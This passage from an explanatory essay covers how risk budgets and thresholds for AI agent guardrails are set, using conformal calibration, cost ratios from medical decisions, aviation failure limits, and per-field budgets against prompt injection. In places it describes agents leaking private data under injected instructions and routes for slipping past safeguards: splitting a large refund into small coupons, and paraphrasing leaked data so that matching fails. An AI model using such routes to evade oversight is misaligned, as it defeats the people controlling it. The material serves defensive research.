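G-CARB did about as well as this random control. With the 5% budget, G-CARB and the control had the same harm rates to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, and repeating the random choice 20 times made almost no difference. With the 20% budget, G-CARB completed 43.6% of tasks for Qwen2.5 and 18.9% for Qwen3. The experiment gives no evidence that tracing the flow of data is better than dropping earlier steps at random on these tasks.

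Both methods did better than scoring the whole history. With the 5% budget, G-CARB completed 10.2 percentage points more of Qwen2.5's tasks than the whole-history version did, and the same share of Qwen3's. With the 10% budget, the gains were 2.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 8.1 for Qwen3. The weights probably explain why random selection also helped. An earlier private read or suspicious text raises the score of later steps even if it is unrelated to them, so dropping earlier steps removes some of these false signals. A scorer that accounted for relevance might gain less from a shorter history.

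### What the budgets cost

The 20% risk budget was so loose for Qwen2.5 that the safeguard never intervened, so the 43.6% completion rate is the model's rate without the safeguard. Tightening the budget to 5% cut harm by 9.8 percentage points and completion by 26.8, which means nearly three completed tasks were lost for each harmful one avoided.

Some completed tasks also involved harm, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many were completed without any. With no safeguard, Qwen2.5 must have completed at least 30.3% of tasks without harm (43.6 − 13.3). With the 5% budget, it completed at most 16.8% without harm, so the safeguard reduced harmless completions by at least 44%.

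The strictest budget stopped almost everything. With 492 calibration tasks, a budget of 2.5% lets at most 11 harmful tasks through, out of an average of about 65 for Qwen2.5 and 110 for Qwen3. G-CARB's median cut-off for Qwen3 was 0.13, and reading a private file scores 0.14, so the safeguard would end the task there. For Qwen2.5, the cut-off ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 depending on how the logs were split, so the agent's ability to do any work with private files could depend on which logs happened to land in the calibration set.

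With the 5% budget for Qwen3, 99.2% of tasks were stopped, but 4.1% still involved harm because some harmful steps scored below the cut-off and came before the step that ended the task.

Yu and colleagues also ran G-CARB live with Qwen2.5 on 64 selected tasks, mainly to check that its decisions matched those in the replay, which they did. G-CARB stopped 22 of the 48 tasks that contained an attack and 7 of the 16 that did not. One of the attacked tasks led to recorded harm.

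### Where tracing the data helped

The case for G-CARB's way of choosing steps comes from tests that Yu and colleagues constructed themselves. In one, 80 tasks leak a private record and 240 are harmless near-misses. A third of the near-misses send only public data, a third read and summarise a private record without sending it, and a third do some private work and then send something unrelated. In the other test, 2,000 tasks of 20 steps each mix private and harmless work, and about 39% of the test tasks end in a leak. With a budget of 10%, every method stopped all the leaks, but they differed in how much else they stopped:

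| Steps scored | Harmless near-misses stopped | All mixed tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed step only | 67% | 39% |
| Whole history | 33% | 100% |
| Last four steps | 33% | 100% |
| Random earlier steps | 67% | 90.5% |
| Connected earlier steps (G-CARB) | 0% | 39% |

G-CARB was the only method that stopped no harmless task in either test. Random selection did badly here because it often dropped the one earlier step that mattered. In the mixed tasks, scoring the proposed step alone worked as well as G-CARB, so some leaks are recognisable without the history. In a simpler version of the first test, with only the leaks and the public sends, using the whole history also worked as well as G-CARB.

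The constructed tasks also suit G-CARB's matching rules because the private data keep an identifier that the rules can follow. When Yu and colleagues removed both the recorded links and the exact text, with the cut-off fixed, G-CARB missed every leak. A real agent could cause the same failure by paraphrasing the certificate. When they deleted a random 20% of the links in the mixed tasks and recalibrated, G-CARB stopped every task.

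### What the task count leaves out

The guarantee covers only harm that the record captures, and nobody has independently checked the record for errors. Yu and colleagues wrote the record's rules themselves and did not compare them with human judgments. The rules detect stolen data by matching exact copies of marker strings planted in private files, so both the safeguard and the record used to calibrate it can miss a paraphrased leak.

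The guarantee, like CORA's, holds only on average. The 200 splits don't show how well a cut-off would work on new kinds of task, because they all reuse the same 984 logs. The benchmark has far fewer than 984 distinct user tasks, so versions of one task could appear in both halves of a split. The results also don't cover what happens after the safeguard hands a task to a person, who might finish the harmful work or make a new mistake.

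A task is also a somewhat arbitrary unit. If the agent saves the certificate in a note during one task and emails the note in another, the second task's log doesn't show the agent reading private data, so the leak can go unrecorded. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities for harm under the same budget, and a task with several harms counts the same as a task with one. Qwen3's 221 harmful tasks contained 257 recorded harms. These were not weighted by severity, so a misdirected message used up as much of the budget as a fraudulent payment.

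## Biopsy decisions and AI filters: deriving the harm threshold from costs

A budget for harmful tasks also leaves out the downsides of blocking tasks. If a developer can say how bad each kind of error is, they can calculate the harm threshold directly.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the loss from allowing a harmful action and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected loss of p × H, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The guardrail should therefore block if

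p × H > (1 − p) × B.

B is how bad it is to block something harmless, and H is how bad it is to allow a harm. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B from blocking and p × H from allowing. These are equal when p is B ÷ (B + H), so that is the harm threshold, C. If allowing a harm is 999 times as bad as blocking something harmless, C is 1 ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.1%.

In the database example, blocking every deletion stopped about 127 harmless ones for each harm prevented. Blocking is therefore right if a harmful deletion is more than 127 times as bad as a blocked harmless one. The threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a harmful deletion being only 49 times as bad, so a guardrail that used the average forecast allowed the deletion.

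The rule goes back to Chow, who studied classifiers that can decline to answer. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper derived the best rule both for a fixed cost per refusal and for a cap on the refusal rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the cost version from Chow's 1970 paper, in which the classifier declines if the expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed cost. This version suits a guardrail that requires a person's approval, because the interruption costs the same whether or not the action is harmful. The threshold is then the cost of the interruption divided by H. For rare, severe harms, the two versions give almost the same threshold (0.1001% and 0.1% in the example above).

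Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule for the general case, in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. B is then the extra cost of blocking a harmless action instead of allowing it, and H is the extra cost of allowing a harmful action instead of blocking it.

One of Elkan's examples is a bank that can refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. For a $100 payment, B is $22 and H is $120, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 15%. For a $10,000 payment, the threshold is 2.1%. It never falls below about 2%, because the bank's earnings from a legitimate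 payment and its loss from a fraudulent one both grow in proportion to the amount.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Suppose a developer counts a clean-up as a gain of 1 if the guardrail allows it and a loss of 1 if the guardrail blocks it. This counts the same benefit twice, which doubles B and nearly doubles C.

### The cost ratio behind a biopsy

Most people find it hard to say how many times worse one outcome is than another, so medical researchers instead ask how high a risk would have to be before someone acted on it. Vickers and Elkin built a method for judging medical tests on this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) explains that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at any lower risk, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad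 as an unnecessary biopsy. This is the cost rule in reverse, since 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. If the answer is ten, they accept nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the threshold is 10%. In their example, a urologist rules out biopsies for patients with a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The urologist also doubts that many patients with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. The researcher needs only a reasonable range of thresholds, not the single correct one.

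With a threshold probability pₜ, they score a test by its *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here N is the number of patients, true positives are cancers found and false positives are unnecessary biopsies. Suppose 25 of 100 men with a suspicious blood test have a dangerous cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25, with 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new marker would cut the unnecessary biopsies to 50 but miss three of the cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on the threshold:

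| Most biopsies worth doing to find one cancer | Threshold | Net benefit of biopsying everyone | Net benefit of using the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, so it is worth using only if a missed cancer is less than about 8.3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The break-even threshold is therefore about 11%. A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of thresholds, so doctors who weigh these harms differently can each see which option is better at their own threshold.

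The same question would work for a guardrail. A developer could ask a company's engineers how many harmless commands they would be willing to approve by hand to prevent one loss of a live database. If they said 999, C would be 0.1%. If their answers ranged from 200 to 2,000, the developer could check whether the choice of guardrail changes within that range.

### A budget implies a price

Setting a cost ratio and setting a risk budget look like different judgments, but they lead to the same kind of rule. Suppose an agent proposes five actions during a task:

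| Action | Minutes saved | Probability of harm | Minutes saved ÷ probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 3 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Update a library | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Clear old logs | 2 | 0.0005 | 4,000 |
| Restructure a table | 12 | 0.004 | 3,000 |
| Delete the leftover database | 4 | 0.0078 | 513 |

If the developer considers one harm as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of work, the guardrail should allow an action if it saves at least 1,000 × p minutes, where p is the action's probability of causing harm. The deletion saves less than the required 7.8 minutes, so the guardrail blocks it and allows the other four actions. Together, those four save 27 minutes, with an expected harm of 0.0056.

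No other selection with an expected harm of 0.0056 or less could save more time. If one did, it would also score higher on minutes saved minus 1,000 × expected harm, but this selection was chosen because it has the highest score. Everett published this argument in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). It works for any set of options and any measure of benefit.

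A developer can also start with a budget and derive the price. A budget of 0.0056 for this task gives the same four actions as any price between 513 and 3,000 minutes. Tightening the budget to 0.0016 rules out restructuring the table and raises the implied price to between 3,000 and 4,000 minutes.

If a harmful action also loses its benefit, the total loss under the cost rule is B + H. Each action has its own harm threshold, equal to its benefit divided by this loss. When the loss is 1,000 minutes, the threshold is 1.2% for restructuring the table and 0.2% for clearing the logs. Using the same harm threshold C for all actions makes the best use of a risk budget only if the actions are equally useful.

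Some budgets match no exchange rate between harm and minutes. With a budget of 0.005, the best fixed selection is to update the library and restructure the table, which saves 22 minutes. No rate selects only those two, because any rate that allows the restructuring also allows the tests and the logs. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, show that choosing at random can meet such budgets. If the guardrail always allows the library update, the tests and the logs, and allows the restructuring 85% of the time, the expected harm is exactly 0.005 and the average saving is 25.2 minutes.

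Franc and colleagues prove a similar result for a budget that caps the average loss among accepted cases. The best rule is again a threshold on each case's risk, but the threshold can be well above the cap. Suppose 900 actions each have a 0.1% risk of harm and 100 each have a 5% risk. Allowing all 1,000 gives 5.9 expected harms, an average risk of 0.59%, so a 1% cap on the average would permit even the actions with a 5% risk.

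### Checking the probabilities

Unlike conformal calibration, the cost rule needs true probabilities. A developer who compared CORA's scores with a cost-based threshold would get meaningless decisions.

To check a filter's probabilities, a developer can group held-out cases by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its cases that turned out harmful. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. A similar check works for a filter's confidence in its own verdicts.

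In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran this second check on six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety filters, using about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. The highest error means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 37 percentage points on average. The dedicated filters did better, with an average calibration error of 0.13 on benchmarks they are not known to have trained on. But good calibration did not make them good at catching harm, as Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

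*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3Guard was among the best filters at telling safe from unsafe content but had less reliable confidence scores than LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875.

Hu also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted on held-out data. These numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. If a model gives a 0.1% probability of harm, dividing the log-odds by 2.7 raises it to 7%, and dividing by 9.0 raises it to 32%. Hu notes that the correction leaves every verdict unchanged. This is because the verdicts use a 50% threshold, and temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%. With a cost-based threshold of 5%, either correction would change the verdict in this example from "allow" to "block".

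These probabilities also depend on how common harm is in the test data. About half of Hu's items were harmful, while real traffic may contain one harmful item in a thousand. For evenly balanced data, Elkan's adjustment formula multiplies the estimated odds of harm by the odds in real traffic, here 1 to 999. The corrected 32% then falls to about 0.05%, below even a 0.1% threshold. The formula assumes that harmful items in real traffic resemble those in the test, and that harmless items do too.

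Calibration is hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter most for severe harm. If a filter estimated every action's risk at 0.1% when the true risk was 1%, every estimate would be ten times too low, but its calibration error would be only 0.009, about a tenth of LLaDA-Guard's. Hu's main measure can also hide such errors because it uses equal-width groups, which can put a risk of 0.1% in the same group as one of 4%.

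More careful grouping would need a lot of data. Among 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 0.1%, a developer would expect one harm. The chance of seeing none is 37% if the prediction is right and 5% if the true risk is three times as high. Recalibration would also need a lot of data, because a correction fitted mostly to ordinary cases may be wrong for very low risks. In the biopsy example, slight miscalibration at very low thresholds made a statistical model worse than biopsying everyone, even though cancer was common.

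Combining several filters adds another source of error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that different ways of combining two probabilities can give results on the same side of 50% that are still very different. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and two filters each put the risk of an action at 1%. Averaging gives 1%. Multiplying the odds, with no adjustment for the base rate, gives 0.01%. If the filters rely on independent evidence, the right answer is about 9%, because each estimate is ten times the base rate. All three results are below 50%, but with C at 0.1%, only the second would allow the action.

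### Charging agent actions to a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies an insurer's accounting to AI agents. A task or customer account starts with a reserve to cover losses. Before each risky action, software estimates how much more the action could lose than a safe substitute, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. The estimate plus a margin for error is the action's toll. If the toll fits within the remaining reserve, the software deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise it uses the safe substitute or asks a person. The software doesn't refund the toll if no harm follows.

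The guarantee requires each toll to cover its action's actual extra loss, except with a small failure probability. If these probabilities add up to at most δ, total extra losses stay within total tolls throughout the task with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 spread evenly over 25 actions, each toll must cover its action's extra loss with probability at least 99.8%. Conformal calibration would need at least 499 held-out cases to reach that level. Chen leaves it to later work to test whether the tolls meet this condition.

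Chen replayed 360 sequences of database actions that three language models had proposed. With a reserve of 5,250 units, there were no losses. A reserve of 6,500 was enough to cover the toll for deleting a whole table. A destructive action then went ahead in 53% of the sequences, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without any safeguard. The reserve's protection was therefore almost all-or-nothing, because one action accounted for most of the risk.

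A simulation of customer refunds, with only five scenarios, showed a more gradual trade-off. "Authority" here is the share of the agent's actions that go ahead, weighted by their importance, and the losses include a charge for refusing legitimate requests:

| Reserve | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

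Going from 100 to 400 costs about $0.90 in extra losses per percentage point of authority. Beyond 400, each further point costs about $6.80. A company that stops at 400 implicitly values a point of authority at between $0.90 and $6.80.

Chen's rule compares an action's toll with the remaining reserve but not with the action's benefit. Early actions with little benefit can therefore use up the reserve before a valuable one comes along. Requiring each action to provide a fixed minimum benefit per unit of toll, as in the five-action example, would reduce this waste.

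An agent could also avoid tolls by splitting a large action into small ones. In an early version of the rules, a $500 refund had a toll of 675, so a reserve of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount, but each was small enough to pass without a toll. Chen prevented this by adding up the payments to each customer over a period and applying the toll to the total before any of the payments goes ahead.

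### Harms that resist pricing

Many people would object to putting a value on a death or an irreversible catastrophe, particularly in minutes of saved work. Franc and colleagues raise a milder objection, that the costs of a wrong answer and of a refusal may have different units, which makes a cap on risk easier to state than a cost ratio. Chen also writes that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget".

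The usual reply is that setting any threshold implicitly puts a value on avoiding harm. If a guardrail allows an action that saves ten minutes and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, its developer has valued avoiding the catastrophe at no more than ten million minutes, or about 19 years, of saved work. A developer can avoid setting such a value only by blocking every action that carries any risk, and the agent could then do almost nothing. In Chen's own experiments, for example, airline bookings have a toll and go ahead once the reserve reaches 750, even though they belong to the class of actions that bind third parties.

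We can use an existing guardrail's error rates to calculate what its design implies about the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. Hu scores a filter by adding its false alarms and misses, weighted by how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The second stage of the Claude Code guardrail lowered the false-alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points but raised the miss rate by 10.4. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800. Missing a command that overwrites a scratch file surely falls below both limits, but missing one that leaks a company's source code may well exceed them.

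The reply shows that developers can't avoid a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the trade-off implied by their threshold is acceptable. Someone who learns that a threshold implies that preventing a catastrophe is worth only as much as saving 19 years of work may reasonably conclude that it is too loose.

A price, like any per-action limit, does not cap total risk. For an irreversible harm, this is a good reason to set the total budget first and derive the price from it.

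The threshold is also hard to apply when one error is rated far worse than the other. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless action, C is about one in a million, and checking that the risk from a group of actions is below C takes as many labelled cases as certifying a risk budget of the same size.

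## Aircraft systems and tool calls: stricter limits for worse outcomes

Aviation regulators have used limits far below one in a million for about half a century, but only for the worst failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, limiting errors in a bank account number or a password more strictly than errors in the text of an email. The main difference from aviation is how anyone could show that a system meets its limits.

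### Five classes of failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the US. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules, sorts failures into five classes by their effects. Four of the classes have a limit on the average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | How often it may happen |
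|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Several times among many aircraft of a type |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | A few times among all aircraft of a type |
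| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Never, as far as anyone expects |

Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one above it. If the limits were meant to keep the expected loss from every failure equal, they would imply that a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times as bad as a major one. The limits are accurate only to an order of magnitude because data on failures are rarely precise. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of 3 in a billion for a catastrophic failure. It doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate probabilities for minor failures.

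Manufacturers also can't meet the limit by averaging a brief risk over the whole flight. Suppose a fault has a 5-in-a-billion chance of wrecking a landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. But the fault matters only during landing, so the FAA would count it as 5 in a billion.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, attributes this rate to historical evidence. The regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so they wanted such faults to cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

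It was impractical to check that every catastrophic failure together stayed below that total. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The weakest step is the division by 100, an assumption that the European guidance calls arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators had started with for all causes combined.

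The limit also looks less strict across a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A catastrophic failure at the limit then has about a 6% chance of ever happening in the fleet. But if the aircraft type has 100 different possible failures at the limit, we'd expect about six accidents. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate targets. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them and their accompanying rules have been acceptably safe in service.

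### Multiplying known failure rates

Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure rate of one per billion flight hours. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log that many.

Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from parts that fail often enough to measure. The FAA gives the arithmetic for a catastrophe that requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed. Suppose a backup part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, and the main part fails once per million hours. The two fail together once per billion hours. If the main part failed once per 100,000 hours, the chance of a broken backup would have to be at most 1 in 10,000 to keep that rate, which more frequent inspections might achieve. About 3 million failure-free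 hours would confirm the main part's rate of one per million, a thousandth of what the direct test needs.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the main part's failures came from a power surge that also destroyed the backup, both would fail at least once per 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as fire, loss of power or the same design error in both parts. It also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is improbable. A calculation that meets the limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

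The FAA applies its numerical limits only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". It doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors, and it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, including those that depend on software. Manufacturers of such systems can follow a disciplined development process, checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this process has to be. It reduces design errors but doesn't give a probability for those that remain.

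### A budget for each kind of field

An agent uses software by sending it tool calls, which are commands with named fields. A payment call might have fields for the account, the amount and a message. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice that the agent reads, the invoice may legitimately affect the amount, but it should not redirect the payment to the attacker's account.

Rahman and colleagues assign each field a role. Recipients and payment accounts are *targets*, passwords and similar secrets are *credentials*, and instructions to run are *commands*. The body of an email is *content*, which untrusted text may often shape. Each role has its own risk budget, and a field counts as violated if untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

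A program scores each field by how closely it resembles the untrusted text the agent has read, minus how closely it resembles the user's request. The developer uses CORA's formula to choose a cut-off for each role, counting only labelled fields of that role. If a field scores above the cut-off for its role, the safeguard restores a trusted value, such as the account the user named. If there is no trusted value, it stops the call or asks a person.

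As with the phone agent's payments, a single overall budget would protect targets poorly, because targets made up only about 12% of the fields in the tests. A 1% budget permits 100 violations in 10,000 fields. If all 100 were among the 1,200 targets, the violation rate for targets would be about 8.3%. In general, a role's violation rate can be as high as the overall budget divided by that role's share of the fields.

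A developer could also guarantee 1% for targets by tightening the overall budget to 0.12%. This would take about as much data as separate budgets, because 0.12% requires at least 833 labelled fields, which would typically include the roughly 100 targets that a separate 1% budget needs. But the safeguard would then apply the same strict standard to email bodies, and block a lot of harmless text to prevent violations that hardly matter.

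The tests used recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions. On InjecAgent, a single cut-off with a 10% budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every target field under attack. On AgentDojo, the same budget allowed violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields in one test and about 5% in a separate analysis averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

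These comparisons give separate budgets an advantage, because the 10% overall budget is much looser than the 1% that Rahman and colleagues wanted for targets. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing a single cut-off to meet the 1% target budget, some of which gave extra weight to dangerous or rare fields. Each exceeded 1% on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%. Separate cut-offs kept target violations at or below 0.3% on all six models.

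Most of the benefit came from giving each role its own cut-off. With new attacks or a different model, role-specific cut-offs stayed within a 2% budget in all eight test conditions, whether they were conformal or ordinary fixed ones. A single conformal cut-off did so in only 57.5% of conditions on average.

### The rarest fields

A 1% budget for a role requires at least 99 labelled fields of that role. Each model had enough targets, between 145 and 531, but only 0 to 22 credentials, depending on the model and the split. The smallest budget the credentials could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

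Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and set a single cut-off for all three. The pool was large enough to support a 1% risk budget on every model, and no credential violations occurred in the tests.

Pooling brings back the problem that separate budgets were meant to solve. GPT-4o's pool had about 500 fields, including 8 to 22 credentials, so a 1% budget allows about five violations. If all five were credentials, 23% to 63% of the credentials would be violated while the pool stayed within budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore don't claim a separate guarantee for credentials. Certifying a 1% violation rate for credentials with 95% confidence would take about 300 examples, but the data from all six models contained only about 91, enough to certify about 3%.

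Aviation sets the strictest limits on the worst failures. Here, a stolen password may be among the worst outcomes, but it gets the weakest guarantee because there are few examples of it.

### What the separate cut-offs cost

The main comparison included simplified versions of earlier defences. "Stopped" means that the safeguard rejected any call with a flagged field, and "restored" means that it put back a trusted value where it could:

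| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, calls stopped | Tasks completed, values restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Blocking whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Fixed cut-off for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One conformal cut-off | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Separate conformal cut-offs | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

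Separate cut-offs stopped every attack but also caused the largest loss of useful work. When the safeguard stopped flagged calls, agents completed 72% fewer tasks than they did without it. Restoring trusted values instead reduced the loss to 28%. With the fixed cut-off, 2.1% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 32.3% of tasks, so someone has to judge whether preventing those last attacks is worth a drop of about seven percentage points in task completion. The drop may be acceptable for bank payments, but probably isn't for calendar invitations.

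Some of this loss may be avoidable. The conformal rule normally uses most of its budget, but target violations were close to zero even with a 2% budget. One likely reason is that many violated fields had the same score, so the cut-off had to exclude all of them or none. A score that separated these fields better could let the safeguard allow more work within the same budget. The results also come from recordings, so the agents could not try another approach after a block.

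The budget would give much less assurance against attacks in ordinary use, where they would be rarer. In the tests, attackers tried to influence between 85% and 94% of the target fields. If attacks reached only one target field in 1,000, every attack could succeed and the violation rate would still be 0.1%, well within a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone to avoid this, much as a monitor can be calibrated on harmful examples alone.

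Even then, the guarantee would cover only the values in fields. An agent could still choose the wrong tool, leave out a necessary step or leak a secret in the body of an email.

### Who sets the numbers, and who checks them

Regulators derived aviation's limits from an accident rate. Rahman and colleagues chose budgets of 1% and 2% without deriving them from an acceptable amount of harm. A company could derive its budgets that way, as the British regulators did. Suppose its staff send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and it decides that an agent may raise that rate by at most a tenth. If the agent could misdirect a payment in five ways, each gets a budget of one in 500,000. This is 5,000 times stricter than 1%, and certifying it with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million labelled payments with no such error.

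An aircraft manufacturer classifies the possible failures and gathers the evidence, and the FAA decides whether the design complies. When tool calls have separate budgets, the developer assigns the roles, sets the budgets and labels the data without needing outside approval. Mistakes in the roles weaken the protection. When Rahman and colleagues gave 10% of fields the wrong role, 1.9% of targets were violated, and when they gave 30% the wrong role, 4.5% were.

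### Why learned systems can't use the same calculation

A developer who combines several filters may not reach one in a billion the way aircraft manufacturers do, because filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. Five filters that each missed 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10 billion if they were independent. But if one attack in 1,000 were worded in a way that fooled all such filters, the combined miss rate would be at least 0.1%, no matter how many the developer added.

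A learned system also lacks parts with known failure rates. Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out under given conditions and expect similar pumps to behave alike. A language model's errors depend on its input, and an attacker can search for text that causes them. These errors are therefore more like design mistakes, which aviation guards against through a controlled development process. That process requires engineers to state what each part should do and check that it does, which nobody can yet do in detail for the inside of a large model.

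Part of this approach can still work for an agent because ordinary software surrounds the model. The FAA notes that even a complex system can have predictable malfunctions. A system that warns of wind shear, for example, can give a false alert, give misleading information or fail to predict wind shear. Software can similarly limit an agent's possible actions. Suppose a payment program accepts only accounts that an accountant has approved. If the agent chose an attacker's account in 1% of payments, and the program wrongly accepted it one time in 100,000, one payment in 10 million would reach the attacker. This calculation still assumes that the two errors are independent, and it would fail if the agent could also edit the list of approved accounts.

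### Numbers in current AI rules and policies

The EU has a risk figure for one kind of AI system, automated driving in fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation (amended text on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure for bringing a system to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

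The suggested rate equals the British regulators' total for all aircraft systems before they divided it by 100, although it counts deaths rather than severe accidents. Showing directly that vehicles meet this rate would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. EU rules have capped most fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 2,000 hours a year, reaching 30 million hours would take ten years. The approval authority instead examines the manufacturer's safety case and runs spot checks and driving tests, and the manufacturer must report on safety once the vehicles are in use.

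*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited sales of self-parking cars possible and left the suggested rate unchanged. The approval authority sets the criteria these cars must meet to pass the tests.

AI developers' policies are less specific, as the 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues showed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets its thresholds by what a model can do. One applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers present a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This limits added risk, as the log-odds trigger in Scientist AI does,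 but the recommendation gives no number for "significantly".

Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide whether such arguments are good enough, which would give them a role like the FAA's. Anthropic (2026) describes its new Risk Reports as quantifying the risk from all its deployed models. Such an estimate can help set a threshold once the company also says how much risk it would accept.

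## A factory and a modified crop: letting the stakes set the plausibility threshold

Aviation regulators respond to worse outcomes by lowering the acceptable probability of harm. A guardrail could instead keep its harm threshold fixed and include less plausible theories when more is at stake. The decision theorist Brian Hill gives a general model of this approach in *Confidence and decision* (2013). He introduces it with the example of a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near some maize farms.

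The factory's fumes would damage the crops if the wind carried them to the farms. The governor's meteorologists disagree somewhat about how likely that is, but the governor thinks "at most 1 in 100,000" represents their estimates well, and approves the factory. The project then falls through, and the next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the land. Its pollen would travel on the same winds, so the experts give the same probability that it reaches the farms. Both the benefits and the main danger, cross-pollination with ordinary maize, are a thousand times as large as the factory's.

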